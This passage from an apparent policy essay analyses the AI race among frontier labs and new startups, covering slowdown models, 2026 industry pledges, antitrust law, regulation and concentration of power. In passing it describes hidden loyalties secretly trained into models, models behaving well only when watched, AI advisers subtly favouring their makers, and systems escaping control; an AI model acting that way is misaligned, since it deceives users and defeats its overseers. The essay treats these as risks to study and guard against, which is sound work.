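Gan also calculates what happens if only one of the three labs in his model slows down. If that lab cuts its capability research from 50 per cent of its compute to 0.06 per cent, the share that would be best for all three together, its rivals cut theirs only to 35 per cent. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, compared with 6 per cent when a common rule binds all three.

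Most of the reduction in risk from the lone lab's restraint comes from removing its own danger. If its rivals hadn't changed their behaviour, the risk would have fallen to 61 per cent, so their response accounts for only 4 of the 18 points. Milder restraint by one lab does only slightly better relative to what all three could achieve together. A lab that cuts its research share to 10 per cent alone lowers the risk to 68 per cent, against 52 per cent if all three do it.

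With more labs, rivals may respond to one lab's restraint by speeding up. When one lab drops back a little, the others' chances of winning rise. Extra speed matters most to a lab with a moderate chance of winning and less to one that is nearly certain to win or lose. In a large field every lab's chance is small, so a small rise makes speed more valuable to it. Gan finds that rivals slow down only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value of a surviving lab, where N is the number of labs. That threshold is 0 for two labs, 3 for three, 8 for four and 15 for five. He sets the prize at three times the value of a surviving lab, which is exactly the threshold for three labs, so they respond only to large cuts. With four labs the prize is well below the threshold, so rivals would want to speed up, although in his main case they are already at their maximum research share and cannot.

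A voluntary promise to keep the slow pace would not last in this model. At that pace, a month of delay removes 0.25 per cent of hazard. A lab acting alone would delay only if the month removed 5 per cent in a field of two, or 12.5 per cent in a field of five. The required reduction is 20 times the actual one with two labs and 50 times with five, so the temptation to break the promise is stronger with five. A law with penalties could make up the difference, in principle for five labs as well as for two.

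### What labs have promised each other

OpenAI made the boldest promise. In its 2018 charter, it committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) points out that the charter never defines such a project or specifies how close to AGI it must be. So OpenAI can decide for itself whether the promise applies.

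OpenAI's promise to help a leading rival made most sense when people expected one clear leader. If OpenAI joined the leader in a two-lab race, the race would end. In a field of five, joining a rival would leave four projects, one of them much stronger, and OpenAI would have to choose which of several similar rivals to help. A new lab founded on safety grounds could make that choice easier if it were an obvious candidate, or harder if it were one more project claiming to be the safe one.

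By June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both proposing joint restraint. Anthropic suggested a worldwide system for temporarily suspending frontier development, on condition that no competitor used the pause to get ahead. Daily Sabah reported that most observers thought this condition would be nearly impossible to meet soon. Each new lab makes it harder to meet, because a single lab that keeps developing is enough to break it. OpenAI proposed a multilateral body that could slow development if necessary, an idea it has put forward in some form since 2023.

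On 28 July, staff from several labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees signed within a day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The count later reached 1,386. The signatories argued that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow AI deliberately, and they asked the American government to help build them. They didn't ask for a slowdown, and the statement doesn't bind their employers. Some went further individually. According to Axios, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that to survive "we must coordinate to slow down".

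Amodei's essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for the industry to slow down together so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all agreed the same day. Amodei thought that slowing down could give safety work an extra year or two. Anthropic also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* In Fudenberg and Koh's model, these pledges are the most useful part of the exchange, because outside evaluation shortens the hidden lag. But a company can withdraw from a voluntary promise more easily than from a legal duty. Axios reported that Alex Bores, a New York politician, has pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken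 or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts.

In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller research runs would continue. In Gan's model, arriving six weeks after two equal rivals would cut a lab's chance of winning the prize only from 33 to 31 per cent, so a lab would lose little by pausing this long alone, and rivals would have little reason to react. Amodei argued that only a law could make everyone comply, and he proposed five principles for it, including mandatory testing, embedded evaluators and speed limits. Within hours, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded by proposing flexible limits on how far AI could surpass human intelligence.

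The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the only document the companies have signed together, does not limit speed. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September. Each company agreed to set up internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire the auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for the controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

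Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from going faster. Better audits could lead to more safety work, but in his model labs respond to the extra safety partly by racing harder. If all three labs raised the share of compute they use for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, they would increase capability research from 50 to 75 per cent. The risk would fall to 54 per cent, compared with 4 per cent if a common rule on speed also applied. The model doesn't measure how well audits catch particular faults, so it may understate the accord's value. Its results still suggest that the accord's dates and committees cannot replace an agreement on pace.

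### What the new labs have said

Only five of the accord's signatories are frontier labs, since Nvidia sells chips, and none of the five is a neolab. John Schulman, co-founder and chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed the July statement, according to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief. His signature is the nearest thing to a neolab's public position on pacing, but he signed as an individual, and the statement did not commit Thinking Machines to anything.

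A neolab's silence is hard to interpret. The White House may have wanted only the largest companies, and a startup without a powerful model has little to slow down. But several of the new labs pitch themselves as different from the leaders, and SSI in particular as safer. If such a lab said publicly when it would stop, and which rivals would have to stop with it, outsiders could judge how different it is. A late entrant can join an arrangement once it has become large, as xAI did. Three years after founding xAI, Musk backed Amodei's call and the company signed the accord.

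### How far antitrust law lets labs cooperate

American competition law was written to make group agreements of this kind fail. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn a few kinds almost automatically, including agreements to fix prices or restrict output. They judge most others under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. A joint promise to build or release fewer models looks much like a restriction on output.

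Felstead applies these tests to four versions of a scheme, proposed by the governance researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which labs pause when a model fails an evaluation for dangerous abilities. If each lab decides for itself to pause, perhaps under public pressure, there is no agreement to challenge. If labs sign a contract to pause together, there is a considerable risk that a court would condemn it automatically. If each lab signs separately with the same outside auditor and promises to stop when another lab's model fails, the arrangement may still work like a joint limit on output, though objective evaluations and an independent auditor would give the labs an argument for the rule of reason. If a law requires the pause, complying with it does not break antitrust law. OpenAI's charter clause is one of the riskier arrangements, because helping a rival requires the rival's consent.

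The same lawyer warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) that antitrust law might prevent the verified pause that Anthropic had raised. Then in September, customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind in a federal court in California (ChinaTechNews, *For once, Big Tech agreed on something*, 2026). They allege that the chief executives' public exchange on 12 September was part of an illegal agreement that deprived subscribers of better products, and they cite the July statement as evidence that it began earlier. The plaintiffs are users in Florida and California (Law360, *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*). To succeed, they will have to show that an essay and three public replies to it amounted to an agreement.

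Officials doubt that labs need an antitrust exemption. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said the law doesn't forbid genuine work on safety. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, suspects an exemption would protect incumbents. These views, collected in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, mostly concern sharing information about threats. The article warns that the 2014 official statement on sharing cybersecurity information, which Woodward alluded to, doesn't necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases.

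The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, is generally favourable to collaboration in AI in its comment on the agencies' 2026 inquiry into cooperation among competitors. But it would judge an arrangement by whether it harms consumers, for example by restricting output or suppressing innovation. Sharing test results would easily pass that test, but labs that agreed to delay a better model would have to persuade a court that the delay made the product safer, or that the court should consider the danger at all. Private plaintiffs can also sue, so a favourable letter from the Justice Department would not remove the risk of a lawsuit. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether a coordinated slowdown counts as ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection.

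The number of labs affects whether they can slow down without an agreement. Courts have declined to treat it as illegal when a few firms watch one another and adjust without agreeing, and two firms can slow down this way in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Ten labs with different investors and locations could hardly do so by observation alone. They would need meetings, common definitions and a way to detect cheating, and each of those is evidence of an agreement. Unless a government imposes the rule, adding labs therefore moves the group from restraint that courts have allowed towards restraint that they may find illegal.

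### What a regulator would have to watch

A government that set a common pace would have to check that every lab kept to it, and how hard that is depends on the rule. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compares several rules, most of them proposed by the AI Futures Project.

| Rule | What the regulator has to check |
|---|---|
| Minimum shares of compute for customers and for published safety research | How each lab classifies its compute, and what safety research it publishes |
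| Pause, with all compute serving customers | That no compute trains or improves a model |
| Pause, with the freed compute moved to safety research | That capability research has stopped and the rest really is safety research |
| Capability research may use only models some months old | Which model the researchers use |
| Ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe | The risk itself, as outside assessors judge it |

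Some of these rules fit the large labs better than the new ones. The AI Futures Project's example of minimum shares gives 70 per cent of compute to customers and 25 per cent to published safety research. SSI has no customers and publishes almost nothing, so it could comply only by changing its business fundamentally. A pause that required labs to use all their compute for customers would leave SSI's chips idle or rented out. Safety research is also hardest to separate from capability research at a lab that describes its whole purpose as building a safe superintelligence.

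The number of labs matters most for the risk ceiling. The AI Futures Project's example allows each company a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe a month. If the companies' risks are independent, one company at that limit would create an 11 per cent risk over a year, three would create 30 per cent and ten would create 70 per cent. To keep the total constant, a regulator would have to lower every lab's limit when another arrived, which would give the established labs a direct reason to oppose newcomers.

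Counting compute is easier than judging risk, since chips and data centres are hard to hide. FutureSearch forecasts that the six best-funded neolabs will together have about 1.7 gigawatts at the end of 2028, more than half of it at Thinking Machines. That is less than a fifth of what OpenAI alone is building towards. A regulator that watched only the largest computing sites would cover most of the danger with a handful of inspections. But it could miss a lab that found a method needing far less compute, which several neolabs are trying to do. Skilled evaluators may be scarcer than site inspectors, because a lab needs someone on site who understands its unreleased models for as long as the rule lasts.

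### Labs that are not yet near the frontier

Defenders of the new labs can reply that these concerns don't apply to the labs yet. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, danger comes from the most capable system, so a firm well behind can work at full speed without making anyone less safe. FutureSearch's central forecasts have the first neolab reaching the frontier in 2031. Until then, an agreement among OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI would cover nearly everything that matters among American companies, and waiting for a dozen startups to sign would only delay it.

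The reply is right about the present, but an agreement that slows the leaders would make it easier for a lab outside it to catch up. Suppose a neolab is two years of full-speed work behind the leaders and advances at 80 per cent of full speed. If the leaders race, the gap grows by 0.2 years every year. If they slow to half speed, the gap shrinks by 0.3 years every year and the neolab catches up in less than seven years. If they stop completely, it catches up in two and a half years. Investors and researchers who dislike the limits would also have a reason to move to a lab outside the agreement, which would speed up that lab further.

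Rivals close behind the leaders are a more urgent problem than the neolabs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause because "the Chinese won't pause". The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted. Gan calculates that a common rule that can delay the final stage by at most 12 months cuts the risk from 75 to 47 per cent, while a rule with no limit on the delay cuts it to 6 per cent. An agreement that left out a strong Chinese lab would therefore lose much of its value even if every American startup joined.

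The rules neolabs will face when they reach the frontier matter more than whether they sign an agreement now. SSI or Reflection would give up almost nothing by promising today to limit its pace, so the leading labs could not trust that promise much. A legal limit on any lab above a stated level of capability or compute would bind a newcomer when it became dangerous. The existing labs would then know in advance that a rival catching up during a slowdown would have to slow down too.

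## Judging whether more labs keep power from concentrating

If a speed limit also applies to newcomers, no lab can use a slowdown to overtake the leaders. The leaders might then stay ahead for years, which worries people who value new labs as protection against any one company becoming too powerful. How much protection a new lab gives depends on what a dominant lab could do and whether the newcomer could prevent it.

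### What one lab could do with a large lead

No company today earns as much as 1 per cent of the world's income, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. Huge projects also need many people to cooperate. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. Staff can refuse, resign or talk to journalists. When Google signed a deal with the Pentagon in 2026, some of its employees were furious, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. A lab that could do its work with millions of AI systems would need its employees' consent much less.

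80,000 Hours describes several ways in which a small group could use this freedom. It could seize a government, for example through military systems that developers had trained to obey one official instead of the law. A lab could also secretly train a model to be loyal to the lab's leaders, and that model could pass the loyalty on to systems it helped to train. Economic change could concentrate power more slowly. If AI companies paid most of a country's taxes, its government would have less reason to look after citizens whose work it no longer needed. People might also fail to notice what was happening if the AI advisers they relied on subtly favoured the companies that made them.

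A company could in theory outgrow the rest of the world. If it began with 1 per cent of the world's income and grew by 50 per cent a year while everyone else grew by 3 per cent, it would have half of the world's income after about 12 years. But it would have to keep its advantage to itself all that time, and a rival a few months behind would prevent that.

These dangers involve both market power, the ability to charge more or serve customers worse without losing them, and political power, the ability to make or block decisions that bind other people. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes how market power could turn into political power. In this scenario, governments that fear falling behind give AI companies special legal treatment, which the companies use to absorb industries such as energy and logistics. Security concerns then lead the companies to partner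 with the state. A company in that position could cut off a whole country, with an effect like a national strike, or deny service to firms it disliked. Carvalho considers this outcome unlikely but catastrophic, and notes that it depends on how cheaply others can catch up with the best models.

Competition between labs weakens market power more reliably than it weakens political power. For example, five labs could undercut one another on price and still all work for the same government.

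| Danger | What another frontier lab could do | Where that fails |
|---|---|---|
| A dominant lab raises prices or cuts customers off | Serve those customers itself | It has no spare chips |
| A lab hides a loyalty in a model that the government uses | Examine the model or supply a different one | The government won't let a rival look |
| An official wants military AI that obeys only him | Refuse the work | Some other lab accepts it |
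| The state comes to depend on taxes from AI companies | Very little | The state depends on the whole industry |

Extra labs could make the official's task easier because, as with open weights, he needs only one willing lab. If each of five labs independently had a 30 per cent chance of accepting the contract, he would have an 83 per cent chance of finding a supplier. Each additional lab also has its own leaders, who might be tempted to seize power.

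### Why the market could tip to one firm

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) explains why competition among labs may not last. Training a large model costs a great deal, but serving one more customer costs little, so economies of scale favor the lab that can spread its training costs over the most customers. The same model can also write code, edit documents and answer medical questions, which gives a large lab economies of scope.

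Markets like this can tip toward one or a few firms. Many firms enter and lose money for years, each hoping to survive, until most give up and the rest raise their prices. Search engines and social networks went through something similar. Korinek and Vipra think AI differs in one important way, because a ChatGPT user gains little when other people join. But users are slow to switch, and their conversations provide some training data, though not enough to be the main source of improvement.

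The number of labs a market can support depends on how fast costs grow compared with sales. If staying at the frontier costs each lab $10 billion a year, and customers together pay $60 billion a year more than it costs to serve them, six equal labs can break even. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute for frontier models has roughly tripled each year. If the cost of staying at the frontier triples each year and the $60 billion only doubles, there is room for four labs after one year, two after two years and one after three. If both triple, there is still room for six. Nobody knows whether costs or sales will grow faster, so economics alone cannot settle whether the market will concentrate.

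The market had not come to be dominated by one lab by the time Korinek and Vipra finished their paper. Their first draft, in September 2023, described a market in which OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead. By November 2024, 16 labs had models that scored higher than the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard based on which answers people prefer. But a lab could pass GPT-4, which was by then 20 months old, and still be well behind. On the same leaderboard, people would have preferred the answers of OpenAI's newest model to those of the original GPT-4 about 71 per cent of the time.

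In 2026 the field is somewhere between one leader and 16 rivals, with five American companies at or near the frontier and the best open-weight models a few months behind. Korinek and Vipra pointed to xAI, whose model reached the top three 17 months after the company was founded, as proof that a newcomer with enough money could still enter. xAI has since fallen back, which suggests that staying near the top is harder than getting there.

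Failed entrants can also strengthen the leaders. In March 2024 Microsoft paid $650 million to license technology from the startup Inflection AI and hired its founders and most of its staff. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra call these "acquisitions-by-proxy" and think the rising cost of training helped cause them.

### How far behind is too far

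A lab that automates AI research could use each model to build the next one faster. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop, and they think it could let the leader keep pulling ahead, as long as progress doesn't become much harder.

The loop can increase the leader's advantage without adding months to its lead. If two labs have equal resources, and each one's speed depends only on how good its own models are, the follower stays the same number of months behind. But the same delay means a larger difference in ability when progress is faster. The table shows how many times as much AI research the leader could do as the follower if both labs' capacity doubled at the stated rate.

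| Time for research capacity to double | Follower 4 months behind | Follower 12 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.3 times | 2 times |
| 4 months | 2 times | 8 times |
| 1 month | 16 times | About 4,100 times |

In the first row, a rival four months behind is a serious alternative to the leader. In the last row, the leader may be able to do things that the rival can't detect or resist. The lead would also grow beyond four months if the leader used its earnings to buy up scarce chips, and it would shrink if the follower could hire the leader's staff or copy its models. 80,000 Hours points out that the follower would still catch up if the speed-up faded.

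So it matters when a neolab reaches the frontier. If AI systems are designing their successors by 2028, as OpenAI predicts, a neolab that got there in 2031 would be too late to check the leader's power when it mattered most. One rival a month behind would do more to check the leader than five rivals three years behind. If research proves hard to automate, neolabs have more time to become a useful check.

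Even a very large lead might not bring dominance. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence, and other analysts who expect spies to wipe out any advantage quickly. They also describe the fear that a country with superintelligence could disable its rivals' nuclear weapons, and warn that the belief that the winner takes everything can start a dangerous race between states whether or not it is true.

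A rival also has to let people use its best model. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society should prepare for advanced AI, expects competing labs to sell their best systems because they would otherwise lose customers. Governments can interfere with that. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Transformer, the White House asked Anthropic in spring 2026 not to give more people access to Mythos, one of its most capable models, apparently because of the model's hacking abilities. The request meant that customers without access had one fewer alternative.

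### Rivals with the same backers

Two labs are not independent checks on power if one supplier can stop both. Korinek and Vipra listed the large technology companies that had invested in nine leading AI companies by 2024. Microsoft, Alphabet or Amazon had a stake in each of the seven Western ones, and Nvidia had a stake in all of those except Anthropic. A February 2024 estimate put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre graphics chips at 98 per cent.

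These links can give the backer power over the lab. Korinek and Vipra warned that Microsoft could strangle OpenAI, because it was then the only company that could provide OpenAI with cloud computing and was also developing its own models. Google was Anthropic's investor, competitor and preferred cloud provider. In October 2024 OpenAI reportedly asked its new investors, including Nvidia, not to fund its rivals.

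The neolabs fit this pattern too. Nvidia is an investor in or a major supplier to at least three of the best-known ones. It has funded SSI and supplies Thinking Machines, and according to Ámbito it joined the $1 billion round for Flapping Airplanes alongside GV, Alphabet's venture capital arm. Flapping Airplanes wants to train models with fewer chips, so its success could eventually make every lab less dependent on Nvidia.

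A minority stake doesn't give an investor control. Nvidia has good commercial reasons to keep small labs in business, because it sells more chips when many labs are competing than when one or two large buyers can bargain down its prices. Google's incentives are mixed, because it profits from renting computers to labs that might take its customers. Investors outside the industry can bring other pressures. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* points out that Amodei worries about autocracies having large data centres while letting such countries invest in Anthropic.

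A rough calculation shows how much a shared supplier matters. Suppose each rival, if free to act, has a 60 per cent chance of stopping an abuse by the leader, by exposing it or by offering people an alternative. Suppose also that there is a 20 per cent chance that a supplier or government on which all the rivals depend prevents them all from acting. The chance that at least one rival stops the abuse then cannot exceed 80 per cent, however many rivals there are.

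| Rivals close to the leader | Chance that at least one succeeds, if independent | The same, with a shared supplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 48% |
| 2 | 84% | 67% |
| 3 | 94% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 79% |

On these invented numbers, two or three independent peers provide most of the benefit that any number of them could. If five rivals share a supplier, a sixth that uses the same one raises the chance by half a percentage point, while a sixth with its own chips and backers would raise it from 79 to 92 per cent. Few startups could be that independent, since almost no one outside the largest technology companies designs chips for training frontier models.

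### One Western project or several

Some people would prefer fewer labs, or only one. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a government programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue for public ownership for a different reason in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They argue that OpenAI and Anthropic gave in to the same market incentives as the companies their founders distrusted. If they are right, a new private lab would add competition but would probably give in to those incentives too.

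The fullest comparison is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough research note. A single project would end the race between Western companies, though teams inside it might still compete. Its effect on the race with China is less clear. Pooling all Western chips could give the United States a longer lead, and so more time to pause when the danger was greatest. But China might respond by pooling its own chips, and a large bureaucracy might waste the advantage. Stopping might also be politically difficult for a project whose purpose was to beat China.

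The effect on security is similarly mixed. One project would have fewer systems to defend and more help from the government, but it would also attract more determined spies. If it grew larger than the separate projects combined, it could have more staff and buildings to protect.

Forethought is most confident about how the number of projects affects the concentration of power. A single project would have no competitor with the expertise to find a hidden loyalty in its models, and no commercial need to sell its best systems. It would also be closer to the government, because a president can supervise one project much more closely than five. Its designers could require it to license its models to competing companies, but its leaders might ignore the requirement once they had enough power. For these reasons, Forethought's best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good, though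 it is very uncertain.

The main reply is that every project is another chance to build a system nobody can control. Several careful projects and one careless one may be worse than a single careful project, and merging them might slow the whole field considerably. Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, below 10 per cent, and acknowledges that a reader with a higher estimate could reach the opposite conclusion. Its conclusion could also be wrong if governments couldn't regulate several competing labs, or could protect only one from theft.

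Forethought disagrees with supporters of a single project who argue that it will happen anyway, so it is better to design it well now. Rising costs favour fewer projects, but a second project can pay for itself as long as total revenue is more than twice the cost of one. If automated research gave one lab a runaway lead, governments could make it sell cheap access to models close to its best, and sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute. A government that wants AI for defence can buy it from several contractors, as it buys aircraft.

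A project run jointly by several governments would fall between one project and several. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) considers this option, which would at least spread control among those governments. Most of the series comes from a line of research that Forethought doesn't plan to continue. The 2024 note concludes that the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the choice between one project and several.

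The case against a single project gives little support for adding a sixth or tenth lab. Forethought's argument is about losing the last competitor, and four of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI would have to drop out before that happened.

### Do slowing rules protect the leaders?

Critics of the leading labs suspect them of calling for regulation to keep new labs out. This would be regulatory capture, in which a dominant company shapes rules to protect itself. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, claims that tighter regulation would entrench Anthropic and undermine its competitors. Cory Doctorow, a novelist and technology activist, is cynical about the AI safety movement as a whole. If the movement has largely invented the danger, rules to prevent that danger would burden small companies without protecting anybody.

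Ben Horowitz and Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in startups, have campaigned for what they call "little tech". The firm's head of AI policy, Matt Perault, argued in The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech* for rules that leave startups free to experiment. Horowitz and Andreessen have also publicly described a White House meeting where officials talked about classifying AI research, as parts of physics once were. The subject came up in The Innermost Loop's *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (2026). State secrecy would be a much higher barrier for startups than an audit, because they can't hire from a field whose knowledge is classified.

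The critics have interests too. Andreessen Horowitz profits when startups grow, but Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* points out that Andreessen has also sat for years on the board of Meta, a much larger company. Meta has created four political committees to fight state AI laws and planned to spend $65 million in 2026, according to Platformer. That August, Mark Zuckerberg published a manifesto that treated AI safety as a question of how widely power is spread. Platformer objected that this leaves out whether people can control the systems.

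Dario Amodei replied to the charge in August 2026. He said that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that would slow down the frontier companies, and that whether regulation helps incumbents depends on what is in it (Fortune, 2026). A hypothetical audit that costs $20 million a year would take 0.1 per cent of the budget of a lab that spends $20 billion, but 10 per cent of the budget of one that spends $200 million. If the rule applied only to labs that spend more than $1 billion, the smaller lab would pay nothing.

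Some proposals spare smaller developers. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #179 Part 2* mentions a 2026 bill whose defenders say it would put expensive requirements on closed frontier labs and none on open models. He complains that opponents still call it an attack on open source, though he admits that he hadn't yet read the bill. According to Transformer, Anthropic has watered down bills in the past, which is odd behaviour whether it wants heavy regulation to protect itself or strict safety rules.

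OpenAI's early statements show how hard it can be to separate commercial motives from safety motives, since the same policy can make a company richer and the public safer. In 2023 Sam Altman told Congress that he didn't want to slow down startups or open-source projects, but that they would still have to "comply with things". Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, defended keeping its models closed and said it would soon be obvious that publishing them was unwise. Fortune (2023) reported that he also acknowledged competition was, for the moment, a more important reason than safety.

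A limit on speed affects newcomers differently from a licence or an audit. Although it narrows the leaders' advantage in capability, it may protect their profits. The leaders could sell their existing models for longer and spend less on replacing them, while a neolab would find it harder to raise money if investors no longer expected it to overtake anybody. According to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026), Anthropic was valued at $965 billion when it suggested a slowdown in June 2026, days after filing to go public, and critics have long accused it of "doom marketing". The suspicion is reasonable, but Anthropic would also have risked a good deal by slowing down, because its valuation depended on rapid growth.

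### When the same lab lowers one risk and raises another

A new frontier lab can expose or replace an abusive leader, but it can also build a system that escapes control. 80,000 Hours accepts that with a sole developer, there would be no competitive pressure to neglect safety and fewer people could misuse dangerous capabilities. But it warns that the struggle to become the sole developer might be more reckless than the competition it replaced.

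The two effects change at different rates as labs join. The table assumes a 10 per cent risk that the leading lab would gain a large lead and abuse it and, as before, a 60 per cent chance that each independent rival would stop the abuse. The last two columns add an accident risk of either half a percentage point or two points for each rival, and treat an abuse of power and an accident as equally bad.

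| Rivals close to the leader | Risk of abuse | Total with 0.5 points of accident risk each | Total with 2 points each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 4% | 4.5% | 6% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 2.6% | 5.6% |
| 3 | 0.6% | 2.1% | 6.6% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 2.3% | 8.3% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 2.6% | 10.1% |

The best number of rivals is three in one case and two in the other. Each new rival removes 60 per cent of the remaining risk of abuse, so the benefit of adding another shrinks quickly, while the accident risk grows by the same amount each time. Shared suppliers would make extra rivals even less useful. The example also leaves out haste, which in the 2026 race models makes existing labs more dangerous when a competitor joins.

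People who disagree about new labs often disagree about these inputs. Someone who fears a coup and thinks misaligned AI is very unlikely would want several more labs than someone who thinks the reverse. The best number would be five with an accident risk of 0.1 points per rival, but one with a risk of five points. Someone who thinks people could eventually recover from a dictatorship, but not from extinction, should also give more weight to accidents.

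Some measures reduce both dangers. Outside testers who look for hidden loyalties may also find goals that nobody intended, because either fault could make a model behave well only when watched. 80,000 Hours also suggests giving the most capable models to several trusted parties, such as Congress and independent auditors, when wider release would be unsafe. These measures let more people examine a leader's model without adding another lab that trains one. Forethought notes that those in power can reverse such measures, whereas a competitor has its own commercial reasons to keep going. But a competitor can also run out of money or sell itself to the company it was supposed to check.

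## Applying the tests to three kinds of new lab

To judge a new lab's effect on the race, it helps to know whether the lab will last and how close it will get to the leaders. Five questions cover the effects described so far.

1. Does it bring new resources? Money that adds chips or people to the field speeds up the race more than money that moves them from one lab to another.
2. How likely is it to reach the frontier while the leaders are still racing? A lab that never gets close puts little pressure on the leaders, but it can't do much to check their power either.
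3. What will it publish or leak? Weights and methods add to the danger only if they go beyond what rivals and the public already have.
4. Would it join a common rule? A published condition for stopping, which outsiders can check, is better evidence than a general promise.
5. Does it add an independent centre of power? It adds less if its chips, money or political support come from the same places as everyone else's.

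The tests give very different results for Safe Superintelligence (SSI), Reflection AI and Mirendil. SSI has been building in secret with no product, Reflection publishes its model weights, and Mirendil sells tools that automate AI research.

### A closed lab with no product

Reports of SSI's funding differ. Singh cites The Economist's total of $8 billion, while Globes put it at $7 billion in August 2026. According to The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера*, a Russian summary of reporting by The Information, SSI had raised over $3 billion before Nvidia added several billion more. The totals probably differ because Nvidia and SSI didn't disclose the size of Nvidia's investment. By The Economist's figures, Nvidia provided $5 billion of the $8 billion.

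SSI expects its deal with Nvidia to increase its compute tenfold within 12 months, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026). Before the deal, SSI relied mainly on Google's chips, The Decoder reported in *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*. While chips are scarce, the deal mostly changes who holds them, since Google can use the chips SSI gives up or rent them to someone else.

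FutureSearch's forecast gives SSI about a 10 per cent chance of a frontier model by November 2027 and an even chance by April 2031. Compute may be a less reliable guide to SSI's prospects than it is for a lab that follows the leaders' methods. Sutskever says that SSI studies "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions". In 2025 he told associates that he had found a "different mountain to climb", according to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. A new method could let SSI catch up with far fewer chips, or it could fail, and outsiders have almost no evidence to judge it by.

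SSI guards its work closely. JNS reported that job candidates had to leave their phones in a cage that blocks signals, and that the company discouraged staff from mentioning SSI on LinkedIn. SSI also planned to release nothing until it had built superintelligence. That plan removes one reason to hurry, since no customer is waiting for the next version. But the first system outsiders could test would also be the most dangerous one SSI had built. The plan may not last. Globes reported in August that SSI could be about to unveil a language model.

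Singh reports that SSI says it intends to advance capabilities while keeping safety ahead of them. In 2025 its website held little more than a 223-word mission statement. SSI's stated intention doesn't explain how it would tell that safety had fallen behind, or what it would do then. A pause would cost SSI less than it would cost OpenAI, because SSI has no sales to lose. But checking that SSI had paused would be harder, because inspectors would need access to a company that hides its work even from job candidates.

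SSI adds little to the balance of power for now. Nobody can switch to it from another lab, and its largest reported investor also supplies its chips.

### A lab that publishes its weights

Nvidia also backs Reflection, having joined a $2 billion round in 2025 that valued the company at $8 billion, according to The Daily Upside's *Reflection Wants to Deliver America's Most Powerful Open-Weight AI*. Reflection has since held talks to raise $2.5 billion at a $25 billion valuation. FutureSearch's funding total of about $4.6 billion probably counts both rounds.

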